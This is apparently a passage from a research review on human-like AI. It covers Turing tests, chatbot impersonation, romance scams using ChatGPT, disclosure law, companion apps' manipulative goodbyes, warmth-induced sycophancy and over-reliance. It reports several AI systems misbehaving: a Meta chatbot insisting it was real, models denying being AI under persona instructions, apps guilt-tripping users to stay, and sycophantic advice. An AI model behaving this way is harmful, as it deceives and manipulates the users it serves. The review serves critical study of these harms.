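Judges took GPT-4.5 for human more often than they did real people. Jones and Bergen think this happened because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and real people don't always write the way judges expect. GPT-4.5 had been told to play a shy 19-year-old, and the human witnesses might also have done better with that instruction.

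The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the successful models won by making mistakes as a human would. So the style that passes for human differs from the helpful, well-punctuated style of an ordinary assistant.

Neither experience with chatbots nor knowledge of language models made judges more accurate. Most judges made small talk, which models handle easily. The few who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions were right more often, although they may have been better judges to begin with.

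Most newer tests have had similar results, but they are small. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on less Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In their final verdicts, 17 of 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three undecided. Judges who relied on language, especially colloquial wording, were wrong more often than right. Those who asked about memories, tastes and feelings did somewhat better. The researchers had asked the model to write its own instructions for passing as human, so it no longer needed an expert to design a persona. With only 36 games, the test could have missed a moderate ability to tell the model from a human.

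People did a little better with group discussions. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants identified the human conversations 61% of the time. The AI versions came from GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which are now old.

None of these experiments closely resembles a scam. The judges knew a machine was present and were looking for it, while a victim usually has no such warning. But a victim may have weeks to notice something wrong and more reason to care. A 15-minute game is therefore weak evidence of whether a chatbot could keep up a deception for a month.

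### Imitating someone the reader knows

Passing as a particular person should be harder, since friends know how that person writes. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one member of the research team, using ten years of that person's private messages. Twenty of the person's friends and colleagues then tried to identify the real person in a text chat of up to ten minutes.

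When the system competed with the real person, the friends who were judging chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the system competed with a friend imitating that person, and the judges chose the system seven times. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The experiment therefore does not show that the system was as convincing as the real person, or that it imitated that person better than a friend could.

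The rules also helped the impostor. Players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. They could not ask questions like "What did I give you for your birthday?", which a suspicious friend could ask in real life.

Wellyanto and colleagues describe the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations based on a volunteer's messages failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Posing as a public figure to strangers is therefore easier than fooling the figure's family. A close imitation depends largely on a private message archive, which also contains messages from friends who never agreed to this use.

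A chatbot may imitate someone with that person's consent. Wellyanto and colleagues imagine an assistant that answers email as its owner would, "with recipients none the wiser". The recipients would still be mistaken about who was writing to them.

### Romance scams

The best evidence of criminal use comes from scams in which someone builds a friendship or romance with a victim by text over weeks, then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency scheme. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and with five victims. Most of the workers were survivors of human trafficking whom criminal groups had forced to write the messages. Victims often lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and many suffered lasting emotional harm.

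From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 interviewed reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate, polish their wording and draft replies. No insider described a scam that ran without people, and senior staff still handled the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums. Charities and survivor networks helped find the interviewees, so the sample may not represent every operation, but agreement among all 34 suggests that the practice is common.

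Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could win trust by itself. They told participants that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, but one was an AI agent. Both followed a plan that was based on real scams but limited to friendship. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants who finished the study, 46% installed the app for the AI agent and 18% for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the AI agent. One described it as "a very good listener" that had made them "feel heard and understood".

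The sample was small, so the two percentages represent only about ten participants and four. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which may explain part of the gap. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, and professional scammers might have done better. Still, the trial shows that a model can pass as human for a week with people who are not expecting a machine.

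Total losses are a poor measure of the harm from AI. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through accounts linked to these scams in four years, but much of that money was stolen before language models became common. Victims usually don't know whether a model wrote the messages they received, so official totals based on their complaints cannot show how much smaller the losses would have been without AI.

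### Companies, researchers and propagandists

The clearest case of a chatbot claiming to be human, which Reuters reported in August 2025, involves Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died of his injuries.

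Nobody was trying to steal from him. The chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages, but according to Reuters, the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. A company that puts a small warning above a persona that claims to be real gives users two contradictory statements, and users see the persona's claim much more often.

Over several months, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They did not tell members that they were using AI. In some comments, the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI text, and its moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers defended it as a way to learn how persuasive AI can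 be in realistic conditions, but after protests they decided not to publish the results.

These comments hid that a machine wrote them and also falsely presented the writer as a survivor of sexual violence. A reader might reasonably give more weight to a survivor's view of the subject than to a stranger's. An "AI" label would have removed that false authority, so the researchers could not have run the same experiment with one.

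Propagandists also use chatbots to imitate the press. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind Storm-2035, an Iranian influence campaign. The operators had used ChatGPT to write social media comments and articles for websites that posed as news outlets. Most of the social media posts attracted few or no likes, shares or replies.

### The "counterfeit people" argument

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Atlantic* in May 2023 that machines posing as people harm everyone, not only the people they deceive. He called them "counterfeit people", by analogy with counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats whoever accepts it, but enough forgeries also make shopkeepers doubt genuine notes. Dennett thought the same loss of trust could threaten democracy, which depends on people being able to inform one another. He wanted governments to make it a serious crime to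 create or pass on counterfeit people.

Public Citizen, a US consumer group, took up the phrase. Claypool (2023), in *Chatbots Are Not People*, argues that until recently people online could assume that a person was writing to them, even if they could not be sure who. The group's *Human-Like A.I. Is Deceptive and Dangerous* calls for a ban on counterfeit humans in commercial transactions and suggests that chatbots call themselves "this model" instead of "I".

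Some evidence points to a loss of trust. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier work in which people had less trust in those they suspected of using AI to write their profiles. Suspicion also affects honest people when no machine is involved: one of the technology workers interviewed by Díaz and colleagues now has to prove to the people she studies that she is human.

The analogy with counterfeit money has other weaknesses. People are not interchangeable as banknotes are, so meeting many fake strangers gives nobody a reason to doubt a sister they see every week. People might respond by trusting strangers online less and people they have met more, which would be a real loss but not a general collapse of trust. A chatbot's answer about a late parcel can also be as useful as a person's, whereas a forged note is worthless. That may be why about half the Americans Pew surveyed did not mind if a helpful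 customer service agent turned out to be a chatbot.

Claypool also stretches the term to cover chatbots that are clearly labelled but still seem to have a mind. Such a chatbot may mislead users about what it feels, but it does not make them doubt whether a stranger is human, so it does not damage trust between people in the way Dennett described.

### Whether plainer assistants would stop criminals

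A company could accept all of this and still object that its assistant's style has little to do with fraud. On this view, criminals use language models to produce text cheaply, in any quantity and language. Even if ChatGPT stopped apologising and saying "I", a scammer could still ask it for a love letter to send to a victim.

The objection is right about the default style. In the Turing tests, models without a persona usually failed, and the models that passed did not sound like assistants. Making ordinary replies more impersonal would not stop criminals from choosing the style they want. Filters do not solve the problem either. Gressel and colleagues ran their scam conversations through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them because a scammer's kind messages look like anyone else's.

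The claim that these models make fraud cheaper is less convincing. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to a model, and that this was the main obstacle to full automation. Yet the same operations used ChatGPT every day, largely because it made their workers' messages more fluent and appealing. Participants in the week-long trial likewise praised the AI agent's attention and warmth. Criminals therefore gain human-like writing from these models as well as scale.

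The ability to write like a caring person contributes to fraud, but an assistant's everyday manner probably doesn't. Developers could hardly remove that ability without also losing the ability to write or translate novels and condolence letters. The objection also applies only to criminals, whereas Meta designed Big sis Billie itself. A plainer persona that never claimed to be real would not have given Wongbandue an address to travel to.

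### What the law requires

Most legislators require people to disclose that they are using AI, rather than regulating the style of its text. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives the article's purpose as helping people recognise when they are dealing with AI, to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". Fadilpašić (2026) points out in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that these duties took effect even though penalties under the Act's rules for high-risk systems are on hold.

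Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. These duties are binding, although the Commission's guidelines on how to comply with them are not. Feleppa (2026), in *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so the limit can be higher for a large company.

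The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and deception by AI among the practices that the Act has prohibited since February 2025.

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, and state laws are narrower. California's law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It may not cover a chatbot that claims to be human just for the sake of conversation. Utah requires businesses that use AI with customers to disclose it if a customer clearly asks. Several states have also added rules for companion chatbots, which are more relevant to dependence.

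Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry labels, including visible notices for readers and hidden marks in the file's data. So Chinese law covers the text itself as well as the conversation, and the EU's marking duty is similar.

### What disclosure cannot reach

Disclosure laws work best on businesses that regulators can find and that want to obey the law. They could have prevented much of the deception in the Meta case, provided the notice was prominent and the persona did not contradict it. Criminal groups that already ignore laws against fraud and trafficking will not comply with Article 50's labelling requirement.

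One alternative is to design the model to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how reliably six models do this in text. The researchers asked the models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under different instructions.

| Instructions to the model | How often it admitted to being AI |
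|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always, with one exception (Hume's EVI) |
| Play a named human character | Less than half the time in most models |
| Play the character and never admit to being AI | Less than 1.5% of the time in every model |

When models had instructions to hide that they were AI, they disclosed it less than 25% of the time, even with an added line requiring them always to disclose it when asked. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and newer ones may behave differently. Gausen and colleagues argue that developers could train models to be honest about this whatever character they are playing, just as they already train them to follow some other safety rules. Users could then enjoy a role-play and still get an honest answer if they sincerely asked whether they were talking to an AI. Criminals could try to undo the training, but that would take more effort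 than typing an instruction.

Even a model that never lied about being an AI would help only people who ask. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges asked a witness directly whether it was human in only 19% of cases, although they knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine. Someone who believes they are talking to a new friend has much less reason to ask. Gausen and colleagues give the example of criminals who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. A frightened parent who gets such a call is unlikely to wonder whether software produced the voice.

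Disclosure by the model also fails when a person passes on its words. Most of the scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues describe copy text from ChatGPT into a chat with the victim. The victim has no direct contact with the chatbot, so it cannot identify itself to them. The scam worker can truthfully claim to be a real person, although the name, the life story and the affection may all be false.

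## Emotional manipulation

A chatbot can emotionally manipulate users even when they know it is a chatbot. Its text can make them feel guilty or curious, so they stay in a conversation they meant to leave. A scammer's affection, by contrast, relies on victims believing that a person feels it.

### What counts as manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make a person's decisions worse. Emotional manipulation steers a choice by producing a feeling that does not fit the facts, or by using a feeling to wear down someone who has already decided.

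A warm tone is not manipulation in itself, since a friendly reply may leave the reader's choices unchanged. Attachment is also distinct from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues warned that attachment can give a company influence, but people can be attached to a chatbot that never tries to sway them, and a pushy chatbot can pressure a new user within minutes.

Philosophers have not agreed on how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main approaches. One holds that manipulation bypasses reason, often because the influence is hidden. This fits subliminal advertising but not guilt trips, which people almost always notice. Another treats manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. The third treats it as pressure that penalises refusal without amounting to force, as when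 a friend threatens to sulk. For AI systems, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests looking at whether a system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is hidden and whether it does harm.

The table applies the main conditions to three replies: a companion chatbot's plea when the user says goodbye, "that sounds hard" before good advice about a quarrel, and a truthful warning that chest pain may mean a heart attack.

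| Condition | Plea at goodbye | "That sounds hard" | Frightening warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works through feeling | Yes, guilt | Slightly, comfort | Yes, fear |
| Bypasses or exploits judgement | Yes | No, the user can still weigh the advice | No, the fear fits the danger |
| Serves someone else's end | Probably, if the company earns more when users stay | Not necessarily | No |
| Hidden | The plea is open, but its purpose may not be | No | No |

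A reply can appeal to a user's feelings without being manipulative. A warning that frightens a person with chest pain helps them grasp how urgent the situation is. The warning would become manipulative if it exaggerated the danger to sell a health subscription.

When a chatbot says "That sounds hard" before giving good advice, the phrase is harmless, but it may make the user a little more willing to accept whatever follows. El-Sayed and colleagues see some risk in any attempt to build rapport, because rapport makes people more receptive to bad arguments as well as good ones.

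The chatbot's plea for the user to stay is manipulative because it gives the user no good reason to stay. Nobody has grounds for saying that the chatbot will suffer if the user leaves, so the guilt the user is made to feel is unwarranted. The plea would be manipulative even if staying were good for the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. The manipulation may be justified overall, but it would still have been better to find another way.

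### What companion apps say at goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when users leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, using 200 replies from each app.

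The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which was the most common tactic. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 13% described the chatbot as holding the user back.

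The paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but software wrote the user's side of every conversation. Its 37% figure excludes Flourish; across all six apps, the share is 31%. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some may have been designed to be possessive. A user who chose a jealous vampire character might read a message describing its hand on their arm as part of the story. This explanation works less well for Replika, which offers a single supportive companion.

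De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then had to say goodbye to it. Jessie sent one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) |
|---|---|---|
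| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

The paper's claim that manipulative farewells increase engagement "by up to 14×" comes from the first two rows. The multiple is large because people sent almost no messages after a friendly goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

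People's ratings of their feelings suggest that curiosity kept them talking after the promise of "one more thing", while anger prompted short retorts to the other replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why they stayed. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. One participant suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST" even after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm. This politeness fits what Nass and colleagues observed.

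The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of manipulation. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the replies were not tested against a real wish to leave. The friendly goodbye also closed the conversation, while the other replies invited an answer. A harmless question, such as what the person was doing that evening, might have kept people just as long. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the effect came from emotional pressure.

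In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. This tactic therefore does not need a long relationship to work, although the result does not show how it affects users who have talked to a companion for months.

Another 1,137 people read one of the farewells and imagined it came from an app they used. The plea and the grabbed arm made them more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. The promise of "one more thing" had none of these effects, although people rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that cared only about its figures would therefore have good reason to prefer the promise.

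### How manipulation can arise without an author

De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the apps' tactics came from training, from developers' instructions or from some side effect of the two. An app could have produced "Please don't leave" without anyone at the company writing it or asking for it.

Suppose a company records how long users stay after each reply, and trains its model to favour the replies that keep them longest. The model varies its wording, so some of its replies to a farewell will happen to hint at a secret. Users who see such a hint send a few more messages, so training makes these hints more common. The company may notice only that its average conversation has become longer.

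Training on human approval can have a similar effect. Someone who describes a quarrel may prefer a reply that takes their side to one that mentions what the other person might be feeling. If enough people prefer such replies, the model learns to take the user's side. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* adds that the incentive to manipulate depends on how easily a system can influence people. If its reward depends on what people do, and it can easily change their behaviour, it can get more reward by doing so.

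This explains how manipulation could arise, but does not show that this happened in these apps. Flourish is consistent with the idea that commercial incentives matter, since it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. But it may differ from the others in other ways, such as the model it runs on.

### What warmth can cost

Training a model to be friendlier can also have unintended effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and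 medicine.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |

The originals made errors in 4% to 35% of their answers, depending on the model and the task, so an extra 7.4 points is substantial. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. The warm versions were also about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse a user's mistaken belief, a form of sycophancy. In the paper's example, a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat gets sympathy and agreement.

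To check whether any further training would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These versions were about as accurate as the originals or better. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on general knowledge. A company that relied on such tests could easily miss the problem. When the researchers instructed models to be warm instead of training them to be, accuracy sometimes fell too, but not as much or as consistently.

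Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so a model that learns warm language from human writing may also learn to soften the truth. Human raters may also reward warmth over correctness during training. In either case, developers could try training on replies that are both warm and honest, such as those of skilled therapists.

The experiment shows that one common way of making models warmer made them less accurate, not that every warm chatbot is unreliable. Companies may use more elaborate training that protects accuracy, and few real users say they are sad when asking a factual question. A wrong answer is also not manipulation in itself, since a chatbot can agree that the Earth is flat without steering the user towards anything. The result matters because "that sounds hard" is harmless only when good advice follows. Training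 these models to be sympathetic made a good answer less likely, especially for people who said they were sad.

### Flattery and later choices

Flattery can affect people's decisions about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people got advice about conflicts with others from either a sycophantic model or one less inclined to agree. Those advised by the sycophantic model were less willing to try to repair the conflict, but they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

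The sycophantic model may have made users less willing to make peace partly because its replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The effect also appeared in people whom the researchers did not consider vulnerable or inexperienced with technology. The experiments measured intentions, so they do not show whether people repaired fewer friendships. Training on approval is still a problem, because users preferred the sycophantic advice and a company that followed their ratings would make its chatbot more flattering.

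### Measuring manipulative design

"Dark patterns" are design features that steer users against their intentions. *DarkBench* (2025) tests language models for them with 660 prompts in six categories, including sycophancy, attempts to keep the user talking and bias towards a brand. Developers can use it to compare versions of a model before release. But one of the categories is anthropomorphism, so a model can score badly for human-like text that does not steer users. The test also scores only the text that models write, and only experiments with people can show whether that text changes users' behaviour.

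*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) provides a checklist for companion apps that covers anthropomorphism and dark patterns separately. The anthropomorphism questions cover whether an app presents the companion as hungry or tired, gives it a past in the physical world or claims that it understands the user's emotions. The checklist can therefore identify an app that is very human-like without pressuring users to stay, or an impersonal one that does pressure them.

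*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts dark patterns by whether they affect what users believe, how long they stay, or what they choose. A chatbot's plea when a user says goodbye affects how long they stay. Flattery can affect all three, since it may confirm a mistaken belief, bring the user back and discourage them from apologising.

### The case against "anthropomorphic seduction"

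In a 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Peter, Riemer and West argue that recent language models match or surpass most people at writing persuasively and empathetically, and at inferring what a user is like. They also argue that telling people not to anthropomorphise these systems will not work, because the systems really do display human-like qualities. They call the resulting danger "anthropomorphic seduction".

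The same three researchers explain how it could harm people in a summary for general readers, *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (2025). Users trust chatbots enough to tell them very personal things. A company could combine this information with the chatbot's persuasive skill, for instance by having a trusted companion casually recommend a product. Telling users they are talking to an AI would not be enough to protect them, so Peter and colleagues propose that companies test and publish how human-like their systems are. Legislators could then set limits for particular uses and age groups. The researchers also see benefits, such as patient tutors and clearer explanations of legal or medical information.

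The evidence that language models are more persuasive than people is less settled than this suggests. The summary describes the journal article as a meta-analysis, which statistically combines earlier results, but the article's abstract calls it a perspective. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* concludes that their effectiveness "cannot be taken for granted" and depends on how they are used. In the research it reviews, messages written by humans were typically more emotionally vivid. Peter and colleagues also cite a finding that Anthropic's Claude 3 was most persuasive when it was free to make things up, but this concerns false information more than human-like style. In the six-country experiment, a more human-like chatbot did not gain more trust overall.

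Their doubts about disclosure have better support. Participants in the farewell experiment knew that Jessie was an AI companion, and many still stayed to hear "one more thing". A rating for human-likeness would have a similar limit, because an impersonal chatbot could use the same line. Testing for the tactics themselves would be more useful.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Readers may object that a program cannot manipulate anyone because it does not want anything. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent to distinguish purposeful from incidental manipulation, and suggests that a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some goal. A model that has only learned that pleas score well might not have intent in this sense.

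*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) answers that the intention can come from elsewhere, such as the designers or the product's purpose. Failing that, the legal test could be whether the company should have foreseen the effect, as in negligence cases. The philosopher Michael Klenk takes a similar view of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that people can manipulate others without aiming to mislead them, if they do not care whether their influence gives the other person good reasons.

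On this view, a company manipulates by design if it instructs a model to discourage users from saying goodbye, or if it discovers that the model does this and keeps the behaviour because usage has risen. Manipulation is a side effect if the company was pursuing something else, such as friendliness, and did not know what the model had learned. Because the user sees the same words in both cases, an investigator would need the company's instructions to the model, its training goals and a record of what it did when it found out to tell them apart. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy, which is how a company should respond to a side effect.

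The law may not cover the milder cases, even when the intention is clear. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that manipulative farewells fit the EU AI Act's concept of subliminal techniques, but an open plea is not subliminal. The version of the ban that El-Sayed and colleagues quote also applies only where significant harm is likely, and an extra minute of chat is unlikely to meet that threshold. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that small losses add up. A person who stays on a platform a little too long may only miss the chance to do the laundry, but over time they can lose years to the habit.

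### Influence that people choose

Emotional influence can also serve the user's goals. As El-Sayed and colleagues point out, people willingly pay for persuasion when they want to learn a skill or lose weight. Someone who asks an app to nag them about smoking has chosen the goal, knows the method and can stop the nagging. It may be unpleasant, but it helps them keep to their own decision. A chatbot that pleads with a user who is saying goodbye works against a decision the user has just announced.

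Some people also choose a human-like companion for its own sake. Users told Guingrich and Graziano that their chatbots offered safe and reliable company, and *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language* (2026) notes that some scholars think human-like interaction can support people's autonomy and well-being. Treating every such choice as the result of manipulation would be patronising. But users who choose a warm companion have not thereby agreed to let it obstruct them when they try to leave. Even a user who wants a clingy character in a story should be able to end the story by saying so.

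### Why users may not notice

Users can easily recognise a chatbot's plea to stay, but they can't tell why it appeared. When a chatbot says "One more thing" as a user is leaving, as a friend might, it may have something to add, or training may have reinforced the line because it keeps people online. The company can look for a pattern across thousands of conversations, but each user sees only their own.

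Flattery is even harder to spot because it feels like good advice. In the experiments, people who received flattering advice thought it was the better kind. To recognise flattery, users would need to know what a more candid chatbot would have told them.

Users' own reports will miss many cases of manipulation, so researchers can measure whether people's beliefs change. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs, at least in the short term, during ordinary requests for advice. The paper builds on that method to test an interface that points out manipulative tactics during the conversation.

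## Over-reliance on a chatbot's answers

A chatbot can mislead people by giving a wrong answer that they accept, even if it doesn't flatter or pressure them. The fear of becoming "too dependent on AI" can refer to this kind of trust or to needing a chatbot for comfort, which is a separate problem.

In 2023, a lawyer submitted a legal brief that cited court opinions ChatGPT had made up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, give this as an example of over-reliance. Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, argue that human-like text makes such mistakes more likely. Like Akbulut and colleagues, they worry that users will trust a chatbot because they feel close to it rather than because it is competent. They think personal pronouns, affirmations and conversational habits encourage this kind of trust. The argument is plausible, but it comes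 from a review of theory and includes no experiment.

### Why more trust is not always harmful

Over-reliance is the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that a user accepts. Under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the user rejects.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot 20 yes-or-no questions and it gets five wrong. The user accepts four of the wrong answers and rejects three of the 15 right ones. They end up right 13 times, because they accepted 12 right answers and rejected one wrong one. A friendlier version of the chatbot then gives the same 20 answers, and the user accepts them all.

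| | Original chatbot | Friendlier chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 0% |
| Times the user ends up right, out of 20 | 13 | 15 |

The user gained three right answers and lost one, so accuracy rose along with over-reliance. Whether human-like text harms users by increasing their trust depends on how often the chatbot is right, so an experiment showing that trust increases does not show harm. If the chatbot is right more than half the time, a user who starts with the rates in the first column becomes more accurate by accepting all its answers.

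The gain disappears if friendliness makes the chatbot less accurate, as it did when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm. If the chatbot gave seven wrong answers instead of five, the user who accepts everything would be right only 13 times. Counting answers also treats all mistakes as equal, though the extra wrong answer might concern the dose of a drug and the three extra right ones only trivia.

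Over-reliance is also hard to measure, because people can reach the same wrong answer on their own. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw an AI system's answers agreed with them 81% of the time, while people who never saw them gave the same answers 58% of the time. Researchers need a comparison group like this to tell how much the AI system contributed.

### "I", voices and greetings

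In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested how 2,165 adults in the United States responded to a language model's use of the word "I". Participants asked a simulated model 20 set questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Its replies began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and were otherwise identical. About half the participants only read the replies, and the rest also heard them in a synthetic female voice.

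The word "I" did not make the system seem more human or more trustworthy overall. It made replies about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on replies about careers. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may have sounded like an expert in the medication replies and like someone's opinion in the career replies. They also think participants may have ignored the opening because it was the same every time.

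The voice had a clearer effect. People who heard it rated the answers as more accurate and the system as slightly more human (by less than one point out of 25). But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were generally no less inclined to check its answers elsewhere. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 1,530 US adults, with an effect of voice and no general effect of "I". The two studies used the same design and may share participants, so the second does not independently confirm the first. In the second study, people aged 18 to 26 also trusted the system less than older people did, regardless of voice or wording.

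*Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people chose to rely on an AI agent, which comes closer than accuracy ratings to showing what they would do with a wrong answer. In each of three experiments, 50 people played a trivia game with AI agents. They saw a question and the opening of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer itself. They could either rely on the agent, and win or lose points depending on whether it was right, or say they would look the answer up later and score nothing.

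In one experiment, two agents used identical phrases, except that one began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings made that agent seem 33% warmer but raised reliance by only 1.7% on average. An offer to assist also raised reliance by 1.7%, although it made the agent seem 8% less human, so seeming human does not explain this small effect well.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a 30% difference in reliance between users who found the agent more competent and users who found it less competent. This difference does not measure an effect of wording, because both groups saw the same greetings. It is also unclear whether perceived competence led to reliance, since people who had decided to rely on an agent may have rated it more highly for that reason.

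The subject of the question affected reliance more than greetings did. When the agent was moderately confident, people relied on it for 58.5% of college mathematics questions and 49.6% of law questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation. If so, some over-reliance comes from a chatbot's resemblance to a calculator rather than to a person.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried to reproduce the experiment on subjects with language models in place of people. Testing new wording this way would be much cheaper, but the simulated users were poor substitutes. With one small model, they chose to look up every answer. The closest match, Mistral Small, differed from the human reliance rates by 22.5 percentage points on average, and its predictions of the differences between subjects were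 less accurate than assuming there were none. The failure is little evidence for or against the original result, but it means that companies still need to test wording on people.

### Seeming kind and seeming capable

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, with an average age of 21, hold more than 2,000 exchanges with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 participants, the researchers varied the model's warmth and competence independently, instructing it to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each. For the other 57, they varied two kinds of empathy: working out the user's state of mind and appearing to share the user's feelings. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

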